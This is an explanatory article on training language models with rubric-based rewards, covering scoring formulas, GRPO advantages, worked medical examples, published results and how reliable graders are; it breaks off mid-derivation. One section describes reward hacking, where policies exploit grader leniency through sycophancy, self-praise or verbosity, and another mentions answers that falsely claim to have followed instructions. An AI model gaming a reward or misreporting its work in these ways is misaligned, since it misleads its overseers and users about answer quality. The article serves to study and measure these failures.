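# Rubric-based rewards for training language models: how reliable they are when criteria are missing or overlap

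## What is a rubric reward, and how does it train a model?

A rubric reward is a score used in training that measures how well a language model's answer meets a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Each criterion has a weight. A second model, the grader, checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of the available points. Training adjusts the model to raise this score. Teachers marked essays this way long before language models existed, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement.

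Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text. Developers then train them further, sometimes with reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, the model, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with a new prompt. The policy has no correct answer to copy and learns only from the scores, so what it learns at this stage depends heavily on where they come from.

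### Rewards that a program can check, and tasks without them

Some tasks are easy to score. A maths problem has a known solution, and a piece of code passes its tests or fails them. Training a model on such scores is usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly published training methods. The model receives a fixed positive reward if its answer is verifiably correct and zero if it is not, however well the answer is written.

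*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, points out that such rewards work only where the output can be checked objectively, and even then usually capture a narrow notion of quality. They can also be sparse. If a problem is hard enough, almost none of the sampled answers are right, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

Medical advice can't be graded by checking whether it matches a single correct answer. Two competent doctors would answer the same patient differently, and both answers could be good, while a third could have every fact right but omit the one warning that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of an answer to an open question depends at once on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality. The older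 approach is to collect many pairs of answers, have people choose which they prefer in each pair, and train a reward model to predict their choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such reward models tend to overfit superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need large volumes of comparisons. These models also return only a number, without explaining what the answer did well or badly.

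A rubric breaks the question "Is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that a grader can answer. Gunjal and colleagues show that the checkable reward is the simplest case, with one criterion, weight 1, and a program as the grader. Adding criteria allows partial credit. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewarding each satisfied constraint gives a denser training signal, because an answer that meets three of five criteria outscores one that meets two, while an all-or-nothing test would give both zero. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is a strong dependence on the quality of the grader.

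Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, which in 2022 used written principles to guide one model's feedback on another's answers. They next describe Rule Based Rewards, which in 2024 turned natural-language rules directly into rewards for safety training. In 2025, researchers including Gunjal and colleagues began to train models with a separate rubric for each prompt. By December of that year, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, described a grader with prompt-specific rubrics as the reward for general tasks, alongside rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent work.

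### The rubric score

Suppose someone asks a model, "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" Lisinopril is a common drug for high blood pressure, and ibuprofen is an over-the-counter painkiller. An invented rubric for this prompt has six criteria, few enough to work through by hand. The table gives the grader's verdicts on four answers the policy wrote.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
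|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mentions the kidney risk | 5 | met | met | no | no |
| B. Mentions raised blood pressure | 4 | met | no | no | met |
| C. Suggests paracetamol | 3 | no | met | no | met |
| D. Says to ask a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | met | no | met | met |
| E. Says to get professional advice first | 2 | met | no | met | met |
| F. Recommends exceeding the label dose | −4 | no | no | no | no |
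| **Points out of 20** | | 17 | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| **Rubric score** | | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.18 | −0.29 | −1.47 | +0.59 |

The rubric score in the table follows the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ for the grader's verdict on it, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

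An answer earns points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids. Each criterion is worth its weight, ignoring any minus sign. Dividing the points earned by the sum of all the weights, again ignoring minus signs, gives a score between 0 and 1. Answer 1 earns 5 + 4 + 2 + 2 points for what it contains and 4 more for not recommending an overdose, so its score is 17/20.

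Some rubrics use other formulas. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, has criteria worth from −10 to 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes its scoring this way: a negative criterion subtracts its points when the answer meets it and adds nothing when the answer avoids it, and the total is divided by the positive points only. By that rule, answer 1 would score 13 of 16, or 0.81, and answer 3 would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. An answer that only recommended an overdose would score below zero.

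Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights. This works because they phrase negative criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and give them positive weights. If the formula included a weight of −4, the weights would sum to 12 and answer 1, with 13 points, would score above the maximum of 1.

The first two formulas give the four answers to a single prompt the same order and relative distances, because each score is a linear function of the other. The choice of formula matters a good deal when comparing results across papers, because a model that scores 0.40 under one formula may score 0.25 under another, even if every verdict is the same.

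### From the score to the update

A score does nothing until an algorithm turns it into a change in the model. Gunjal and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues and the DeepSeek team all use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. Its central idea is to mark on a curve. The algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and for each answer computes an advantage:

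$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate the expected reward for a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward as that estimate, so it doesn't need the network.

In the example the average is 13 points. The answers deviate from it by +4, −1, −5 and +2. The squares of those deviations sum to 46, a quarter of that is 11.5, and the square root, 3.39, is the standard deviation. Dividing each deviation by 3.39 gives the advantages in the table. (It makes no difference whether one starts from points or from shares of 20, since the factor cancels.)

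Each token (a word or fragment of a word) then receives its answer's advantage. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training increases the total of these products, which makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the steps small, the algorithm stops counting further gains from a token once its ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference copy of itself. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and ran 300 training steps; *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question.

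Several things follow from this arithmetic that are not obvious from the rubric alone.

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers the policy wrote in the same group. Answer 2 states the most heavily weighted fact in the rubric and earns 60% of the points, but training still makes it less likely because the other answers scored slightly better on average. In a group with three copies of answer 3, it would have had the highest score. The update also applies to the whole text, so the sentence about the kidneys in answer 2 becomes less likely along with the rest of the answer, while answer 4, which never mentions the kidneys, becomes more likely. This effect should average out over many groups, since the kidney warning is worth five points wherever it occurs, but no single update isolates the sentence that earned the score.

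A criterion has no effect when all the answers get the same verdict on it. F adds 4 points to each answer and 4 to the average, so the two cancel. F matters only when some answer breaks the rule, and even then it may matter less than one would hope. If answer 1 had also recommended exceeding the label dose, its score would have dropped to 13 points and the group's average to 12, leaving it an advantage of about +0.39. Training would still have reinforced the answer, including the overdose advice, because a weighted sum lets points from other criteria offset a serious error, and 4 points is a small penalty for this one.

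Finally, the model can learn from a group only if its answers do not all earn the same score. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the algorithm's update rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and notes that the estimate depends on the group's size, the diversity of its rewards and the convention for the standard deviation. The other common convention, which here divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, would give answer 1 an advantage of +1.02. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give the four answers advantages of +0.20, −0.05, −0.25 and +0.10. The signs are the same under every variant. Dividing by the standard deviation scales each group to the same spread, so four answers within a point or two of one another produce updates as large as four answers ten points apart. If the grader is noisy,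 those one-point differences may be mostly noise.

### One verdict per criterion, or one rating for everything

So far the grader has returned a verdict on each criterion, and a formula has combined the verdicts into a reward. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation and compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees the prompt, the answer and the entire rubric and returns a single rating. They instruct the grader to rate the response from 1 to 10 "based on how well it satisfies the rubrics", considering them all together. They then rescale the rating to the range from 0 to 1 and use it as the reward.

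With explicit aggregation, anyone can look up why answer 4 got 15 points and dispute the verdict on B. The weights are also visible, but somebody has to choose them, and it is hard to explain why a weight should be 0.7 rather than 0.6. Gunjal and colleagues sorted their criteria into four categories and set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common mistakes that the answer should avoid.

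With implicit aggregation, nobody has to set the weights in advance, but the grader still has to weigh the kidney warning against the paracetamol advice, and its rating doesn't show how it did so. The grader might treat D and E as the same piece of advice, whereas a fixed sum would always count both, and a rating of 7 doesn't show whether it did. The scale is also coarse, with at most ten distinct ratings for sixteen answers. Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless got their strongest overall results with implicit aggregation, and they consider the choice between explicit and implicit forms to depend on the application.

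In practice, graders don't always fit neatly under either name. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the grader reads the whole rubric at once but returns a yes-or-no verdict on each item, which saves calls and keeps the sum explicit. The grader in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) sees one criterion at a time and can answer yes, part or no. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another large open model, also allows "partially satisfied" when the grader scores research reports. The formula can include partial credit, for example as a verdict of 0.5, but the grader then has one more distinction to make.

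### Who writes the criteria

Experts write some rubrics. For example, physicians wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria in HealthBench. But this takes a lot of expert time, and a training set may need a new rubric for each of tens of thousands of prompts, so in most training work a language model writes the rubrics.

To generate rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. Weights were 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, for about 20,000 prompts in each field. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so most had the minimum number or close to it. Pitfalls made up 13% of the medical criteria.

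The reference answer shapes the rubric. One of the medical prompts describes a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious partial correction of about 150, so the rubric gives five points to an answer that recommends about 150. A grader can check this without knowing any medicine, because it only has to look for the recommendation. The method is attractive because the criterion already contains the expertise, so a fairly cheap model can apply it. But a mistake in the reference answer carries over to the rubric, and training then rewards it.

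Tasks that require a model to use tools may have no reference answer. In *ARISE-RL* (2026), one model writes both the task and its rubric. It must call tools first, so that every criterion is based on tool results rather than the model's memory.

### Reliability, validity and reward hacking

Educational measurement also provides two terms for judging a score. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent gradings of the same answer agree. Validity is the extent to which the score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. If ten graders all give answer 3 its 8 points out of 20, the score is reliable. Its validity depends on whether an answer that says only "ask your doctor or pharmacist first" deserves 8 points, which adding more graders can't settle. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) draws on earlier warnings against mistaking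 agreement between graders for validity, and concludes from recent research that rubrics can give reliable scores that aren't valid.

A lack of validity does more harm in training than in an exam. An examiner with a flawed mark scheme misjudges some candidates, but a policy in training writes thousands of answers against the same scheme, and training reinforces whatever raised the score, even for the wrong reason. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. This can happen without any intent by the model, because training selects by score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the known forms of reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a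 judgment of quality that depends on neither the training grader nor the rubric.

The score can go wrong in three places, and the ibuprofen example has room for all of them.

The grader can make mistakes. Suppose answer 2 remarks in passing that people with high blood pressure should be careful with medicines, and the grader counts this as meeting criterion B. Answer 2's score rises to 16 points and the group's average rises to 14, so answer 2's advantage moves from −0.29 to +0.57. This one wrong verdict out of twenty-four causes training to make answer 2 more likely instead of less likely. It also halves the advantage of answer 4, which had mentioned the blood pressure properly.

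The rubric can omit something that matters. None of the six criteria concerns whether the rest of the answer is true, so a text that met A to E and then invented an alarming fact about lisinopril would earn 20 points out of 20, even from a perfect grader. Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to separate this fault from grader error. They find grader error by comparing the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models using the same rubric. They find faults in the rubric by comparing strong graders' preferences with and without it.

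Criteria can also overlap. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tells its rubric-writing model to keep criteria atomic and low in overlap, so that one error does not lower the total repeatedly. Overlap can reward the same content repeatedly too. "Check with your pharmacist before you take it" meets both D and E, so this short piece of advice earns four points, as many as the warning about blood pressure. Without E, answer 2 would score above the group's average instead of below it. Real rubrics contain such pairs. The one for the acidosis patient gives five points for applying the bicarbonate formula and three more for showing the steps of the calculation, and an answer that writes out 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 has done most of what both criteria require.

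## What has training on rubrics achieved?

Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical rubrics, including the one for the acidosis patient, to test whether a rubric makes a better reward than a plain overall rating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini graded its answers. They did a second set of runs with the science prompts.

The runs differed in what the grader was given. In the simplest run, it had only the prompt and the answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 10. In another, it also had a reference answer and rated how well the policy's answer compared with it. In the rubric runs, the grader had a separate rubric for each prompt, with either explicit or implicit aggregation. Another run used the same four criteria for every prompt: the answer should be correct, complete, concise and useful to the person asking.

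### What HealthBench measures

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Each item is a health conversation, and the model has to write the best possible reply to the user's last message. Some conversations came from a language model and others from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. They have several turns and are in several languages, and the users include patients and clinicians.

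HealthBench conversations have an average of nearly ten criteria, written by physicians. A criterion might be that the reply includes a particular fact or avoids technical jargon. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) names GPT-4.1 as the grader. The benchmark also sorts its results by seven themes and five axes of quality, including accuracy and communication.

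The average over all this can hide poor results. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that performance drops by a third in the worst case, and that models remain unreliable in emergencies and at asking for information they lack. HealthBench also measures only how much of what physicians wanted is in a reply, not what a patient does after reading it.

### The gains, and where they come from

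In the main runs, the best rubric reward beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, so 31% could mean a rise from 20 points to about 26.

A smaller experiment gives more evidence about the cause. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others, which already had rubrics written by physicians. All the rubric runs in this table used implicit aggregation.

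| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain overall rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubric run beats the plain rating by 12 points. Showing the grader a reference answer without a rubric gains 7.8 points, and rubrics without references gain 8.1. Both give the grader information about what a good answer to the particular question contains, which seems to matter more than the format. Turning the reference into a rubric adds another 4.2 points, which is the fairest estimate here of what the checklist itself contributes.

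In Gunjal and colleagues' table, their weakest rubric variant and rating against a reference differ by 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations, with no error bars. This doesn't support their claim that even the weakest variant "significantly surpasses" the other method.

The 1.1-point lead of the model-written rubrics over the human ones is also too small to mean much. Another comparison in the paper, with the same training and test sets, gives 37.2% for full rubrics that the same model wrote with references, 1.3 points from the 35.9% above. Gunjal and colleagues sensibly call the two kinds of rubric comparable. That would still be useful, since physicians are expensive, but it doesn't remove them from the process. Clinicians had vetted ideal answers for 4,203 of the HealthBench conversations, and the model that wrote the best rubrics presumably worked from these.

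The generic criteria did poorly in the main runs. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to such criteria missing each prompt's specific requirements and the common mistakes in answering it. The table fits this explanation. "The response is correct" adds little to what a grader would check anyway, whereas "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" gives the grader the answer.

Other details of the rubric mattered surprisingly little. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the labels that mark a criterion as essential or optional raised it to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls didn't change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric can't easily foresee which mistakes the policy will make, so its pitfalls are too vague to penalise much. The size of the model writing the rubrics also made little difference. Without references,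 the score was 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32.7% with rubrics from a 72-billion-parameter one.

The main gains come from implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. They are evidence that a rubric helps a grader, but weaker evidence for adding up separate verdicts on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle", although the models trained that way did beat both the original Qwen model and its instruction-tuned version.

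### How independent were the tests?

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test. If it scores a certain phrasing too highly, training makes that phrasing more common, which then raises the test score. New test prompts don't help, because the grader's bias applies to them too.

HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a policy that has learned to mention more of the things a checklist might contain will score higher on it, whether or not its answers have become more useful. This favours rubric training over training on the plain rating, which never rewarded the policy for covering a list. In the smaller experiment, the training and test prompts came from the same collection, and the relative gain over the plain rating was 50%, compared with at most 31% in the main runs.

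The multiple-choice result is more independent because GPQA-Diamond is scored without a rubric. An answer is right if it gives the correct letter, and length itself adds nothing to the score. A program reads the letter, and GPT-4o is used only when the program finds none.

But the gain is modest. A relative gain of 7% would raise an accuracy of 35%, for example, to about 37.5%. Gunjal and colleagues tested each model ten times with the answer choices in different orders, so their error bars show how much the test results vary, but not how much they would change if someone repeated the training.

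The comparison also mixes the effect of using a rubric with the effect of giving the grader the right answer. The model that wrote the science rubrics was given the reference answers and instructed to make the final answer an essential criterion when the question called for a clear conclusion. The rubric therefore often contained the right answer, while the grader in the plain-rating run had to work it out. Gunjal and colleagues claim only small but consistent gains over the run in which the grader was given the reference answer. Some of the 7% probably comes from better information about which answers were correct, which a reference answer alone can also provide.

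### Results from 2026

Later experiments have repeated some of these weaknesses and avoided others. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, trains a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tests it on 500 more. A model writes the training rubrics and experts write the test rubrics, so the policy can't succeed just by learning one rubric writer's habits. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite grades the responses in both training and testing. The experiment also compares only two ways of generating rubrics, so it doesn't show how either compares with a reward that doesn't use rubrics.

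*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) comes closer to an independent test, using models that answer questions about images. The final answer to such a question often has a checkable value, but the steps towards it don't. A rubric can give partial credit to an answer that reads a chart correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake. When a criterion concerns a definite value, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it. A language model judges the remaining criteria.

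Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three public collections of questions, once with the ordinary checkable reward and once with rubrics. They averaged each trained model's scores on 15 public benchmarks, which cover mathematics, counting, charts and documents. Compared with the ordinary reward, rubrics raised the average from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first collection, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third.

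Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with rubrics, and the rival reward was strong, so gains of one or two points mean more here than they would on HealthBench. However, for each method, Yu and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and reported the copy with the best average on those same 15 benchmarks. This inflates both methods' scores, and chance may account for part of a small difference between them. The rubric runs also used a specially trained grader and new rules for combining the scores, so the gain can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

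Partial credit helps most when an all-or-nothing reward would give every answer in a group the same score. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often that happens. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds on a given prompt with probability $p$. In a group of $G$ answers, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is

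$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.1$ and eight answers, 43% of groups are wasted. The waste is greatest on hard prompts, where the policy has the most to learn.

Bansal and colleagues work at Vanguard, an investment company, and train a small Qwen3 model to rewrite questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team condensed the explanations into four criteria. The reward blends the resulting rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, up from 6.5% with a success-or-failure reward. (More than half the groups still gave the policy nothing to learn from, which is a long way from the paper's suggestion that a graded reward almost always tells answers apart.)

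The trained model found up to 6% more of the relevant passages among its first three search results, and a measure of how high the first relevant passage ranked rose by up to 6.7%. These measures need no grader, but they are close to what the model was trained on, because the reward already included a score for placing relevant passages near the top. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the rubric. The experiments also used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions, so they provide little evidence about finance.

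### Use by laboratories and outside them

Companies, including DeepSeek, have also used rubric rewards to train large models. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a different arrangement, in which the model grades itself. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and ranks them. Some rubrics express the general values the company wants in an assistant, some exist to prevent reward hacking, and staff write others for particular kinds of instruction. K2 can weigh a rubric against its own judgment unless the company has made that rubric mandatory, so its grading is very different from the fixed sum in the ibuprofen example.

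A model that grades itself could easily drift towards giving high scores to whatever it already writes. To counter this, Moonshot keeps training the grader on tasks with checkable results while the policy trains, in the hope that any improvement in its grading will carry over to tasks whose results can't be checked. For instruction following, Moonshot also added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

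The report credits the self-grading method with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want, but gives no figures. K2's good benchmark results also reflect the rest of its training. Reports like this one show that a laboratory uses rubric rewards and thinks they are worth the effort, but not how much the rubrics contributed.

The method has spread to other kinds of writing. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies it to deep research, in which a model searches for sources, reads them and writes a long answer with citations. Each question has its own weighted rubric, and the grader scores only the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes two systems for other long texts. Writing-Zero trains a reward model to compare pieces of creative writing according to written principles, and ACE-RL generates new criteria for each instruction.

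A small team can now try training on rubrics cheaply. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct through Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines. Grading the whole run with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $12, not counting the training itself. They used 402 prompts with complicated instructions from the AdvancedIF benchmark, keeping 81 of them for validation. Experts had written an average of 7.4 criteria for each prompt.

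The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. On the validation prompts, the best of ten saved copies of the model scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training, and the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. The answers became a third shorter, so added length does not explain the higher scores. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and the answers still failed some criteria about content and facts.

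Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best copy of the model using the same 81 prompts on which they report its score, and they acknowledge that their significance test (p = 0.032) does not account for this choice. On IFEval, a separate test of instructions that a program can check, the model improved slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). They also had the original and trained models write new answers and had a different grader, GPT-5.4-mini, score them. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. Because both the answers and the grader had changed, they could not tell which caused the drop.

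## How much do graders disagree with themselves and with one another?

When Rao and Callison-Burch had a second grader score new answers from their trained model, about two-fifths of the gain disappeared. Interpreting a result like this requires knowing how much one grader's scores vary when it grades the same answer again, how much scores change when a different model does the grading, and how far the scores are from an expert's. These need to be measured separately because a grader can do well on one and badly on another.

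### Grading the same answer again

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a grader agrees with itself. Their method scores maths solutions against rubrics and credits each step of the reasoning separately. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, grade each of ten solutions ten times. Its repeated verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983.

Each verdict therefore has little noise, but a rubric score adds up many verdicts. The ibuprofen example has 24 of them. If each had a 1.7% chance of changing on a second grading, independently of the others, at least one would change in about a third of regradings. The test is also very small. Rubrics in another check by Xie and colleagues had between six and seven items per solution, so the ten solutions in this test probably gave fewer than seventy distinct verdicts. It is also easier to judge whether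 a student expanded a product correctly than whether a doctor's warning was clear enough.

Repeating the identical input also misses much of a grader's unreliability. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate travel plans for groups of two to eight people on a scale of 1 to 10, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on every repeat, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for one set of plans had a variance of 1.77, a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

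The team then made 55 new versions of each plan that changed the order, layout or wording but kept the facts. Gemini's variance, zero on exact repeats, rose as high as 1.72. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. This is the more relevant test for training, because the answers in a group nearly always differ in wording as well as substance. (A language model wrote some of the new versions from a list of the plan's facts, so a few may have become slightly better or worse.)

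Breaking the rating into parts did not reliably reduce its variance. For plans with eight travellers, Gemini's variance was 1.57 when it gave a single overall rating, 0.82 when it rated five fixed qualities and a formula combined them, and 2.22 when it answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, the format closest to a rubric reward. The checklist may still be the better reward if it separates good plans from bad ones by a wider margin, which these variances don't measure.

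### Changing the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several possible training graders with the majority verdict of their three stronger models, on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of verdicts in both fields. GPT-4o-mini, the grader in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% in medicine and 67.5% in science.

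The weaker graders mostly erred by crediting criteria that the majority rejected. In medicine, 37% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts did this, while only 1% rejected a criterion that the majority credited. Because these errors mostly go in one direction, they don't cancel out over many answers, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

In educational measurement, "severity" is a grader's tendency to score low or high across the board. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it for twelve models on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet all twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a grader by correlation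 would have missed these differences in severity.

The study is a single-author preprint that fixed its hypotheses before data collection and reports the ones that failed. Its design is unusually complete, with no missing scores, so the variance in the scores can be divided by source. The last column of this table adds what happens to each source when a single grader scores a whole GRPO group.

| Source of variance | Share | In a GRPO group with one grader |
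|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% | remains, as the signal |
| Differences between prompts | 3.5% | cancels |
| Grader's overall severity | 16.7% | cancels |
| Grader's extra severity on some prompts | 1.0% | cancels |
| Grader's reaction to particular essays | 14.3% | remains, as error |
| Repeated grading | 7.8% | remains, as error |

Graders differ most in severity, but this should do the least harm in training because it changes every score in a group equally and so cancels out, like criterion F in the ibuprofen example. The 14.3% of variance that comes from graders ranking the same essays differently is a bigger problem, and it is nearly twice as large as the variance from repeated grading. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and all of the variance from repeated grading, depending on the model.

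Severity can still matter in other ways. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the models compressed the scale, scoring strong essays too low relative to weak ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which undoes an even compression but magnifies the noise by the same factor. Differences in severity also make scores from different graders hard to compare. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the Brazilian scores by 133 points on average, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the exact version of the grader.

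### Agreement with experts

Xie and colleagues also compared their grader with two of the paper's authors, who judged 664 rubric items on 100 solutions from training. The grader matched their verdicts on 89.3% of items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The grader had agreed with itself on about 98% of verdicts, so grading again would usually repeat the same disagreements with people. The paper gives one figure for the two authors together, which doesn't show how often they agreed with each other.

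In medicine and science, the three strong models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against human graders on macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives met and unmet verdicts equal weight. Mahmoud and colleagues put this in the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and on PRBench, another benchmark. A grader can hardly score much higher when the experts it is compared with disagree about which criteria an answer meets. GPT-OSS-120B's 92% is its agreement with other models, whose verdicts differ from people's noticeably more than 92% might suggest.

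For the English essays, Sunkavalli had scores from two independent, trained human raters, whose average severity differed by at most 1% of the scale. The gap between the harshest and most lenient of the eleven models was 15% to 33% of the scale. This gap is larger partly because it compares the extremes of eleven models rather than a single pair, but on a matched measure the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters. The best model's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between the two raters on one of the four essay sets and larger on the other three.

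### What noise does to the advantage

Wrongly crediting answer 2 with criterion B reversed the sign of its advantage. A grader can also reverse the sign of answer 4's advantage by overlooking its remark about blood pressure. The answer's score would drop from 15 points to 11 and the group's average from 13 to 12, changing the answer's advantage from +0.59 to −0.31.

Missing the paracetamol suggestion or wrongly deciding that the answer recommends an overdose would have the same effect on answer 4. Xie and colleagues' grader differed from the human verdicts 10.7% of the time. If each verdict had that chance of being wrong, at least one of these three verdicts would be wrong 29% of the time. The repeat test suggests an error rate of slightly under 1% per verdict, which would reduce the 29% to less than 3%. A developer who looked only at repeat gradings would greatly underestimate the risk.

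Zheng and colleagues derive a general formula. Write $r_j$ for the reward that answer $j$ deserves and $\xi_j$ for the grader's error on it. GRPO compares the observed reward $\hat r_j = r_j + \xi_j$ with the group's average, which contains errors too:

$$\hat r_j - \bar{\hat r} = \underbrace{(r_j - \bar r)}_{\Delta_j} + (\xi_j - \bar\xi)$$

Assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The answer's own error enters with weight $1 - 1/G$, because it also moves the average, and each of the other $G-1$ errors enters with weight $-1/G$. The variance of the combined error is therefore

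$$\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)^2\sigma^2 + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\sigma^2 = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

The advantage has the right sign unless this error outweighs the true gap $\Delta_j$, so

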